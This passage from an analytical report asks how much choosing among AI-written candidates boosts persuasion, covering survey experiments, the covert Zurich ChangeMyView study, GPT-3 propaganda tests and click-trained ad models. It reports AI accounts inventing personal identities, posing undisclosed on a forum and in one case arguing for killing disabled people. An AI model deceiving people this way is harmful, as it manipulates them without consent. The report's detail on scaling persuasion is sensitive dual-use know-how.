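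Some indirect evidence counts against this explanation. The 8B model should write more duds than the 405B model, so it should gain more from selection. Averaged over the versions with and without fine-tuning, the 8B model gained 2.7 pp and the 405B model gained 2.1 pp, a difference well within chance. Fine-tuning on conversations from stronger models should also have reduced the number of duds, yet the fine-tuned models gained nearly as much from selection as the others. Neither comparison is precise enough to rule the explanation out, and it could still be right if all the Llama versions wrote duds at a similar rate.

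The reason for the gain matters a great deal for predicting how selection will affect better models, though hardly at all for someone who only wants a more persuasive chatbot. If most of the gain comes from removing poor messages, it will shrink as models improve, and an ordinary quality filter would provide it without training data from 56,283 conversations.

### Is the measured gain a lower bound?

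Hackenburg and colleagues argue that their result is likely a lower bound, because the scorer only chose among replies to the same prompt.

Choosing across all eight prompts would give the scorer only slightly more variety. The average effects of the eight prompts have a standard deviation of about 1.2 pp. If the effects of replies to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 2 pp, pooling the prompts raises the standard deviation to about 2.3 pp. With the same scorer accuracy, the gain for the Llama models would rise from 2.3 to about 2.7 pp.

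The facts-and-evidence prompt was about 2 pp more persuasive than the average of the eight prompts. If selection works as well on its replies as on others, a sender who always used that prompt and selected among its replies would gain about 4.3 pp over using the average prompt without selection. This would work better than also including replies from worse prompts, which would lower the pool's average quality by more than the extra variety would help.

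The data show little sign that the best approach varied a lot from person to person or from turn to turn, which could still give choosing across prompts an advantage. One of the eight prompts described the main strategies and let the model switch between them, and it was less persuasive than the facts-and-evidence prompt.

The gain could also be smaller elsewhere. The researchers' Llama models were less polished than the chat versions most people would download, so selecting among their messages may have helped more than usual. A better scorer would increase the gain, but a better base model might reduce it, so it is safer to treat 2.32 pp as the result for these models than as a minimum.

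### Selection compared with other changes

The same study measured several other ways to make an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.50 pp | GPT-4o from August 2024 |
| Selection, Llama models | +2.32 pp | The same models without selection |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt | +2.29 pp | A plain instruction to be persuasive |
| Ten times the training compute | +1.59 pp | The trend across 17 models |
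| Selection, commercial models | +0.63 pp | The same models without selection |
| Personalization, all methods | +0.43 pp | The same models without personal data |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.26 pp (not significant) | The same models without fine-tuning |

The researchers randomly assigned selection, prompts and personalization, so those gains are causal effects. But the compute figure is a trend across models that also differ in other ways, although it was similar (+1.83 pp) among the open models with identical chat training. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but only OpenAI knows what it changed between them.

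Among the open models, Llama 8B with selection was 1.3 percentage points more persuasive than Llama 405B without it, even though the 405B model took about 50 times as much computation to train. Someone who can only run a small model would gain more from selection than from any other change in the study, provided they have access to a good scorer.

Selection is a lower priority with a commercial model. In Study 3, it added 0.80 pp, while the facts-and-evidence prompt added 2.81 pp. The prompt is a paragraph of text that anyone can copy, whereas selection required tens of thousands of earlier conversations with known outcomes, a custom scorer, and twenty candidates for every reply. Switching from the older to the newer GPT-4o added over four times as much as selection and required no other work from the sender.

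The combined effect may be smaller than the sum of these gains. Both the prompt and selection increased the number of factual claims in the conversation, so selection may add less when the prompt already asks for facts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalization and training reached 15.9 pp, but that estimate doesn't isolate selection's contribution.

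## What does the Reddit ChangeMyView experiment show about selection?

The Reddit experiment shows that AI-written comments chosen by a language model can persuade people who don't know an AI wrote them. It doesn't show how much the selection helped, because the model had chosen every AI comment the researchers posted. The only unselected comments in the comparison came from humans, who differed from the AI accounts in many other ways.

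The evidence is also weaker than for the survey experiments in the previous section. The University of Zurich researchers described their results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and then decided not to publish a full paper. The work never went through peer review.

### How the researchers produced each comment

From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers commented on 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members. They used the following procedure:

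1. A language model with web search screened out posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the training data of some of the writing models ended there.
2. A program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups, balancing the groups by topic and readability.
3. In the personalized group only, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
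4. One or more language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. An LLM judge compared the candidates in pairs in a single-elimination tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A researcher also reviewed each comment for harmful content. The accounts looked like those of ordinary users, and nothing in the comments disclosed that an AI had written them.

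In the generic group, the writing models received only the post's title and text. In the personalized group, they also received the guesses about the poster. Both groups used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-aligned group used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that earned deltas before the experiment, to teach it the forum's style and unwritten rules.

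### The delta rates

The researchers measured the share of comments that earned a delta. They left out posts that later disappeared, leaving 478 of the 1,061. They compared each group's rate with the rates of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. "Experts" in the table are those users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

| Group | Comments that earned a delta | 95 per cent interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
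|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13 to 25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5 to 14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human top-level comments | 2.7% | 2 to 3% | – | – |

The groups were small, with about 160 posts each and about 70 successful comments in total, judging by the published rates and intervals. For a study of this size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, personalization would have had to raise the delta rate by roughly 12 points, from about 17 per cent to nearly 30 per cent. The observed difference was 1.2 points, and the data are compatible with personalized comments doing anything from about 7 points worse to 9.5 points better than generic ones.

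### No group received unselected comments

In the researchers' diagram of the procedure, the tournament comes after the writing step for all three groups, so the experiment has no randomly drawn comments from which to calculate a selection gain. Generic comments earned deltas 16.8 per cent of the time, but the published figures don't show how much of that was due to selection. The base models may write arguments good enough to reach that rate even with a judge no better than a coin toss, or the judge may have been excellent and the same models might have managed only 10 per cent without a tournament.

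The researchers don't report the judge's accuracy, identify the judge or give its instructions. The experiment couldn't have measured how well the judge ranked the candidates, because the 15 losers were never posted. As calculated earlier, even a judge with a 70 per cent chance of advancing the best candidate in each round would pick it as the final winner only about a quarter of the time.

In the generic and personalized groups, the candidates came from three base models, so the tournament also selected between models. A sender could get some of the same benefit by finding the best model once and using it for every message, just as it could by finding the best prompt.

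The researchers already had 16 candidates for every post, so they could easily have included the missing group by posting a random candidate in half of the cases. But getting a precise answer would have required many more posts. If selection raised the delta rate from 14 to 17 per cent, a study would need about 2,300 usable posts per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers kept only 45 per cent of their posts, so they would have had to comment on about 10,000, which would have taken more than three years at their pace.

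### Why the human baseline doesn't help

The AI comments reportedly earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Even if that is right, it compares a whole AI system with human commenters. Selection is only one part of that system, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

The human figure depends heavily on which comments count. The researchers used only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post and which the forum requires to challenge the poster's view. They counted a human comment as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the thread below it, which favours the humans. Counting every comment gives a much lower rate. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of how storytelling affects persuasion, uses a collection of ChangeMyView threads from 2013 to 2015 with 11,643 deltas and 1,017,724 comments. That is 1.1 deltas per 100 comments, but 57 per 100 posts.

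Human commenters also put in less effort. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of the comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, and found that the median AI comment was 226 words long. Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the percentile rankings are meaningless because very few people are willing to write that much. That seems too harsh, since the rankings leave out casual users and the experts included in them had a long record of success. But even an expert doesn't write sixteen drafts of every comment, and a fair test of the AI's writing would compare a single AI draft with a single human draft.

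The AI accounts also replied quickly, when the poster was more likely to be reading. The researchers say their results held after they accounted for the delay between post and comment, but they give no figures.

A bigger problem is that the AI accounts could invent personal experiences. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes a planned prompt that prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to make up a persona and share details of its past. One account claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose relatives were strict on immigration. Willison points out that people or machines that may fabricate such stories could well do better in debates than those that stick to the truth. Some human users presumably make things up too, but the AI accounts did it routinely. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9 per cent of the archived comments claimed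 a demographic, professional or personal identity. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand.

The Decoder suggests that the invented identities were part of the personalized condition. That can't explain all of them if each condition produced about a third of the archived comments, because 42.9 per cent of those comments used an invented identity. The archive doesn't record each comment's condition, so nobody can use it to compare the conditions directly.

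The tournament may have made fabrication more common. If the judge rated personal stories as persuasive, it would have picked candidates with invented experiences more often than a random draw would. Part of any gain from selection would then come from choosing the more effective lies. Checking this would require the losing candidates, which aren't in the archive.

### What happened to the other posts?

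The analysis excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts, more than half, because they were no longer on the forum. This could bias the results, since whether a post survived may have depended on the replies it received. Posters who felt attacked might be more likely to delete their posts than those who changed their minds. ChangeMyView also expects posters to answer their challengers within three hours, and someone who loses interest is unlikely to keep the post within the rules or to award a delta. Excluding these posts would raise the AI's delta rate.

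Munger calls this post-treatment bias, meaning that the researchers filtered their data by something that happened after the comment and possibly because of it. He argues that this could account for the entire effect, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between AI and human comments. Even if none of the 583 missing posts led to a delta, the AI comments would have succeeded about 70 times in 1,061 attempts, or 6.6 per cent, which is still more than twice the human rate of 2.7 per cent.

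The missing posts matter more for the weaker results. If each group started with a third of the posts, the same assumption would reduce the community-aligned rate to about 4 per cent, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 6.5 per cent, so it would no longer be clearly higher than the rate for human commenters.

The researchers' plan would also exclude posts because of what the AI had written. As Munger quotes it, a researcher would review each comment "before or shortly after" posting, delete any that were ethically problematic or revealed that an AI had written them, and discard the associated post. The extended abstract doesn't give the number of rejected comments.

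Press reports give totals that seem to contradict the published rates. The Decoder reports 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or 7.7 per cent, about half the average rate in the extended abstract. The researchers gave the figure of 137 on Reddit while defending the study, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of an article by the news site 404 Media.

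The two sets of figures can both be right. If the 478 analysed comments earned about 70 deltas, the other 1,305 earned about 67, a rate of 5 per cent. Some of these other comments were on posts that later disappeared. Others may have been hidden by shadow bans, which let an account keep posting but stop other users from seeing its comments or awarding them deltas. The researchers said that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks (Ho, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, *Washington Post*).

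Follow-up replies, by contrast, explain very little of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never commented twice in the same thread. The archive also covers five subreddits (separate Reddit forums), so some of the comments may not have been part of the ChangeMyView experiment. The researchers wrote their extended abstract while the experiment was still running, so the press totals may include later comments.

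If all 67 extra deltas came from the 583 missing posts, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 12.9 per cent, which is a rough upper limit. The true rate is therefore probably between 6.6 and 12.9 per cent, lower than the 14.6 per cent average for the posts that survived.

The difference matters most for the claim that the AI outperformed nearly all human experts. The community-aligned group's 9.0 per cent put it ahead of 75 per cent of experts. The researchers don't say whether they dropped deleted posts when calculating the experts' rates. If they didn't, an overall rate of 7.7 per cent would rank lower. If they did, the experts' rates are inflated in the same way and the original ranking is fairer.

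### Why did the fine-tuned model do worst?

The community-aligned comments earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones, even though the model that wrote them was trained on successful comments. If the two methods were equally good, a difference of 7.8 points between groups of this size would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but not strong evidence, because the study had several groups to compare.

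The most plausible explanation is that the researchers trained the model to imitate weaker writers. The training examples were comments by ordinary forum users, whose overall success rate was 2.7 per cent. Keeping only the winning comments may have barely raised the quality of the examples, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' survey experiments. Fine-tuning on them would make GPT-4o write more like a typical user, which would make it less persuasive if it already argued better than typical users. The examples in the survey experiments came from AI models, which may be why fine-tuning did no harm there.

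But the groups also differed in which models wrote their comments. The generic comments came from three models, while the community-aligned ones came from GPT-4o alone. If Claude or Llama wrote better comments than GPT-4o, the generic group would have done better even if GPT-4o hadn't been fine-tuned. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require a group with comments from ordinary GPT-4o using the same prompt.

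Selection could also have contributed to the gap. Using three models probably gave the judge more varied candidates, but fine-tuning on comments by thousands of people may have made GPT-4o's replies more varied too, which would help the community-aligned group. The judge may also have been worse at ranking comments written in the forum's casual style, if it rated polished writing as more persuasive than it was. These explanations would be easy to test by posting random candidates from both groups. If the gap disappeared without the tournament, selection would be the cause.

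### Consent, invented identities and the aftermath

The people who received these comments had asked strangers to challenge their views, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The accounts that answered them posed as, among others, a male survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter, and a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). The personalized comments also relied on guesses about the posters' ethnicity and politics, made without their consent. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

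The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after collecting their data.

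The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their original plan to personalized and fine-tuned ones without going back to the ethics committee. They filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologize, review how the study had been approved, and advise against publication. They thought publishing the results would encourage other researchers to experiment without permission.

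The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule but defended the experiment. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with informed consent can't show what a malicious actor could achieve. They also said that ChangeMyView users explicitly ask for counterarguments, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they told the moderators that the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

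Their argument about realism has some merit. The moderators suggested following OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, but researchers can't use a copy to learn whether the original poster would have given a delta to a new comment. They can study covert persuasion in other ways, though. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which argued against their views without telling them.

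The safety checks are harder to defend. The researchers claimed that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Critics also worried about harm to the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

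The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. But the university considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team.

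The researchers then chose "of their own accord" not to publish, the university told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). The decision respected the moderators' wishes but left basic questions open, such as which model judged the tournaments and how many posts each group lost. Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't answer them in their 2026 analysis, because the archive contains the accounts' posts but no record of how the researchers chose them.

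## What is gained when people or live tests choose the messages?

Selection by people or live tests can add a good deal of influence when the messages vary widely in quality, as they did with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Readers of the best of three GPT-3 articles were about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with the article's claim than readers of an average one. Campaign ads vary less in absolute terms, but simulations suggest that a campaign with at least $1 million to spend could win 30 to 60 per cent more votes from the same budget by testing its ads first.

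### People choosing among GPT-3's drafts

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested both selected and unselected messages, which the Reddit researchers did not do. They took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each one's topic. The prompt contained the original article's main point, in a sentence or two, and three unrelated propaganda articles as a guide to style. The researchers discarded outputs that were much too long or too short, but didn't otherwise filter them.

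In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Their answers on the other four topics, which they hadn't read about, served as the control. The results are percentages of people who agreed, not points on an opinion scale.

| What participants read | Share who agreed with the claim |
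|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, all articles | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with an edited prompt, best of three | 52.7% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

A person read all 18 articles and removed the two that didn't make the intended claim, which raised average agreement by 2.1 points (third row). Removing two articles could raise the average that much only if they were about 19 points less persuasive than the others on their topics. The average article raised agreement by 19.1 points, so those two had persuaded hardly anyone.

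Selection clearly worked here by removing articles that didn't make their point. The person who removed them only had to check for that, which doesn't require being a good judge of persuasion. Removing failed messages may also explain much of the gain for the Llama models in the 2025 survey experiments.

Choosing the best of three articles had a larger effect, but part of the rise from 43.5 to 52.7 per cent came from editing the prompt. The researchers stated the claim in plain English and corrected the example articles, which added 2.9 points without any selection. Selection added the remaining 6.3 points.

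The researchers identified the best article on each topic from the survey answers rather than having a person choose it, so the 6.3 points are what a sender could gain by testing articles on readers. A human curator would do as well only with near-perfect judgement.

The researchers used the same answers to choose the winning article and to measure its effect, which also exaggerates the gain, but probably not by much. If they spread participants evenly across articles, each article had about 390 readers and its result had a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 6.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 7.4 points across the articles' results. Chance would then account for about 11 per cent of the variance, and the true gain would be about 5.6 points. The researchers could have avoided the problem by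 choosing the winners with half of the readers and measuring the winners' effect on the other half.

Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, also had to discard most of GPT-3's messages. They used several kinds of prompt to generate 92 messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. Only 22 were usable without editing, because the rest were inaccurate, irrelevant or not an attempt to persuade. One rejected message described a "CAIV-19" nasal spray that US regulators had supposedly approved.

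The researchers chose ten of the usable messages to represent the AI's best work and compared them with ten from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each of 852 participants read one message without being told who wrote it. Those who read a GPT-3 message rated it as stronger and more effective than CDC readers rated theirs, and had more positive attitudes to vaccination afterward. The difference in attitudes was largest among unvaccinated people. On a nine-point scale from negative to positive, they averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC message, while vaccinated people averaged 3.61 and 3.46.

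A second experiment with 1,496 people produced the same ranking when the messages had no label. But labelling the GPT-3 messages as AI-written lowered their rating for argument strength from 3.93 to 3.60 out of 5, the same rating that unlabelled CDC messages received.

Karinshak and colleagues didn't measure what curation added, because nobody in their experiments rated the uncurated messages. The comparison with the CDC also favours GPT-3, since they picked GPT-3's best messages but assumed the CDC's were good. With only ten messages from each source, a few unusually good or bad ones could account for much of the difference.

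Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because newer models make such obvious mistakes far less often. A person who only removes failures would therefore add much less. To get a large gain, the person would have to rank several competent drafts by persuasiveness, which neither study asked anyone to do.

Real propagandists have since adopted AI, but the evidence on them also doesn't show how much their editors contribute by choosing what to publish. *Generative propaganda* compares articles about Ukraine from before and after a Russian-backed website started using AI tools. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published much more without becoming less persuasive.

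### Testing campaign ads on voters

Political campaigns often choose between finished ads by testing them on voters. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 of these tests from the 2018 and 2020 US elections in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, covering 617 video ads and over 500,000 respondents. People rather than AI made the ads, but the tests show how much real messages differ in their effects and what a sender gains by finding the best one.

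Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran the tests through a company called Swayable. Respondents watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, such as one about smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had access to every test of this kind on the platform, so campaigns couldn't hide disappointing results.

The researchers separated real differences between ads from chance variation. The table shows the average effect and the standard deviation of the true effects, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. "Downballot" races are for offices below the presidency.

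| Election | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The estimate for the 2020 downballot races is so uncertain that there may be no real differences.

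Across the three sets, the standard deviation is about half the average effect. An ad one standard deviation better than average is therefore about 50 per cent more persuasive, though the difference may be only a fraction of a point.

Campaigns would struggle to find these better ads by following general rules. The researchers coded each ad's tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features to see whether these predicted its effect. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a significant result in the same direction every time. In that comparison, "pushier" ads improved a candidate's favourability more in both 2020 sets, but the pattern didn't hold for vote choice.

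Hewitt and colleagues then simulated how many votes a campaign would gain by testing. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to produce and $2.50 per respondent to test, and that a campaign that doesn't test its ads spends $200 on advertising for each vote it gains. Under these assumptions, a campaign should spend about 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing, including the cost of making extra ads to test.

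A campaign with $1 million would gain about 1,600 votes by testing ads and airing the winner, on top of the 5,000 it would win by spending everything on airtime. One with $5 million would gain about 15,200 on top of 25,000. These gains of 32 and 61 per cent account for the money the campaign diverts from airtime. The larger campaign benefits more because it can afford better tests and shows the winning ad to more people. The researchers worry that testing therefore increases the influence of money in elections.

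The tests in the archive were probably too small to produce gains like these. The 2020 presidential ads had about 720 respondents each, and the average experiment in the archive compared about four ads. If opinions have a residual standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier in the report, the results of such a test would correlate at only about 0.4 with the ads' true effects. By the gain formula, airing the top-scoring ad of four would add about 0.14 points, or 17 per cent of the average effect, compared with 0.35 points, or 41 per cent, for a perfect test.

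The simulations also assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and the field. The researchers estimate that an ad's effect in the field is only about a hundredth of its effect in a survey, but as far as they know, nobody has tested whether that proportion is the same for all ads. If some ads do well in surveys because respondents have to pay attention, or because their effects are strong at first but fade quickly, a campaign could pick the wrong ad.

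There is some evidence that test results are stable over time. In a reanalysis of experiments that tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. But both tests were surveys, so this doesn't show whether the same ads would also do better on television.

### Training the writer on clicks

Online advertisers can measure responses to real ads, but usually they measure only clicks. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues used past clicks to train AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The researchers are all current or former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and sells the ads.

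They first trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads. The ads in each pair had the same image and targeting but different text, and the reward model learned to predict which had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They then used the reward model's scores to train the writing model through reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to produce high-scoring text. They didn't use the scores to choose among its finished messages.

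The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. Half got AdLlama, and half got a version of the same base model trained only to imitate good examples. The click-through rate was 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent of views compared with 3.1 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent.

Selection still affected the result, because advertisers chose which of AdLlama's suggestions to use and Meta's delivery system then favoured the versions that performed best. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more versions in total for about the same number of ads, so the delivery system had more candidates to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may therefore have come from selection during delivery rather than from better writing, and the test can't separate the two effects.

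The reward model picked the better ad in only about 57 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If its scores and the click-through rates are jointly normal, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The gain from selection is proportional to this correlation, so using the reward model to choose among finished drafts would achieve only about 22 per cent of the gain from a perfect scorer.

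The reward model's true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than 57 per cent, because the click data are noisy. For an ad with 2,000 views, the minimum in the training data, a click-through rate of 3 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so these data sometimes label the worse ad as the better one.

The reward model had one advantage over the scorer in the 2025 survey experiments, because its training data contained competing messages for the same occasion, while each conversation in those experiments had only one reply per turn. But Meta's system gives more views to versions that are doing well, so the two ads in a pair may not have reached comparable audiences.

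Training on clicks can also go wrong. Jiang and colleagues had to penalise long ads, and when they trained for too long, the text became repetitive or irrelevant even as its scores rose. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a similar failure, in which the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7 to 43.7 per cent after standard fine-tuning on test results.

Researchers have plenty of data for this kind of training. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) uses 150,817 versions from 32,487 live tests by the news site Upworthy. Email senders have similar records. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) cites work by Angelopoulos and colleagues, who trained a model on such tests to write subject lines that got more clicks than human-written ones.

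In all these cases, the outcome data was used to change the writer, so the results don't measure the gain from choosing among messages. Even a test that measured this gain would only show an increase in clicks, and a "shocking" headline may attract more readers without changing what any of them think.

### Testing or predicting?

A test on readers measures the responses that a scorer only predicts. The cost of a good test depends mainly on how much the messages differ in their effects. The assumptions behind the table are 16 messages, a residual standard deviation of 20 points, a cost of $2.50 per respondent (from the campaign simulations), and enough respondents for the results to correlate at 0.8 with the true effects.

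| Standard deviation of true effects | Respondents per message | Cost of testing 16 messages | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 180 | $7,100 | 2.8 pp |
| 1 pp | 710 | $28,000 | 1.4 pp |
| 0.34 pp | 6,150 | $246,000 | 0.5 pp |

When the differences between messages are half as large, a test needs four times as many people to detect them as reliably, and choosing the best message gains half as much. Tests therefore need fewer people when the messages differ more, which is also when testing helps most.

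Language models remove one of the main costs in the campaign simulations, the cost of producing the messages. Sixteen video ads would cost $240,000 to produce, but a model can write sixteen emails for almost nothing, which leaves only the cost of the respondents. A sender who will use the winning email a million times could easily justify that expense. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so it can't test every set of candidates first and has to rely on a scorer.

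Live tests that measure clicks don't require paid respondents, but they do need large audiences. To distinguish a click-through rate of 3.1 per cent from one of 3.3 per cent with 80 per cent power, an advertiser needs about 120,000 views of each version. Some people in the test also see the losing versions, and a sender with a small mailing list may have few people left to receive the winner.

Predictions take hours instead of weeks, but they are least reliable for unfamiliar messages. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that model predictions could recover the results of Upworthy's tests after calibration against human data, but only with particular methods. The conditions that make this work can't be verified for a new message, and they are less likely to hold the more it differs from earlier ones. In the campaign archive, for example, features that went with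 persuasive ads in 2018 often didn't in 2020.

A sender with a reusable message can use a scorer to narrow a hundred drafts to a handful, then test those on readers. Including a few randomly chosen drafts in the test would show whether the scorer's shortlist was better than chance.

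## Can models tell in advance which message will persuade?

Models can predict to some extent which message will persuade, but nobody has measured how well they choose among AI-written messages. In the most relevant test, the best language-model scorers picked the more successful of two Reddit replies 61 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Political professionals do barely better than guessing. The gain from selection is proportional to r, the correlation between scores and true effects, so scorers this weak can add only a little.

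### Three tasks that look alike

The campaign chatbot has twelve draft replies to a woman worried about her heating bill. One scorer might forecast how far each reply will move her opinion, another which reply most people would call persuasive, and a third which reply a second language model would prefer. Researchers describe all three as predicting persuasiveness, but only the ability to forecast opinion change directly produces a selection gain. The other two abilities help only if the replies that people call persuasive, or that another model prefers, also tend to change opinions more.

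Opinion change is also harder to predict for a purely statistical reason. Researchers can average several people's impressions of the same text to get a fairly stable label, but most of the change in one reader's answers has nothing to do with the message. If messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (pp) and readers' opinions have a residual standard deviation of 15 pp, even a perfect scorer's ratings would correlate at only about 0.13 with individual readers' changes. A poor result on a benchmark that uses single readers' answers may therefore be due more to noise in those answers than to flaws in the scorer.

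### Political professionals barely beat chance

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked members of the public and political practitioners, whom campaigns pay for this kind of judgement, to predict which of 172 written political messages were more effective. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

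This is consistent with the GPT-3 studies, where people only had to discard failed drafts. Political practitioners don't seem to learn from experience how to rank competent messages, perhaps because they rarely find out how a message would have done against the alternatives.

Tests like this somewhat understate forecasters' accuracy because the measured effects contain sampling error. If the effects of two messages truly differ by half a point, the survey may rank them in the wrong order.

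### Forecasting whole experiments

Language models look far better at forecasting in the best-known study. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would answer after seeing each version of an experiment's materials. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions. These predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

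The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data (*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, 2025), so GPT-4 wasn't simply repeating published results. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues have since published a version of the GPT-4 study in *Nature*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants (*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, 2026).

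The 0.85 figure describes forecasts across 70 experiments on different topics rather than among messages for the same position on one issue, so using it as r in the gain formula would be a mistake.

A forecaster can be much better at predicting effects across a whole archive than among messages on the same side, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the messages in an archive argue for a policy and raise support by 3 points on average, while the other half argue against it and lower support by 3 points on average. Within each half, the effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a forecaster knew only which side each message took and predicted +3 or −3 accordingly, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.83 with the actual effects. But it couldn't help choose among a chatbot's candidate messages, because they all take the same side and would get the same prediction.

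GPT-4's forecasts probably reflect more than that, but their correlation with the true effects would still fall on a narrower set of messages. Suppose each forecast is the true effect plus an error, and the errors stay the same size. The correlation would then drop from 0.85 to 0.63 if effects within one issue vary half as much as those across the archive, and to 0.37 if they vary a quarter as much.

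Matching human forecasters is also weak evidence that a model can tell which message will persuade, because Broockman and colleagues' results suggest that people are close to guessing for messages like these.

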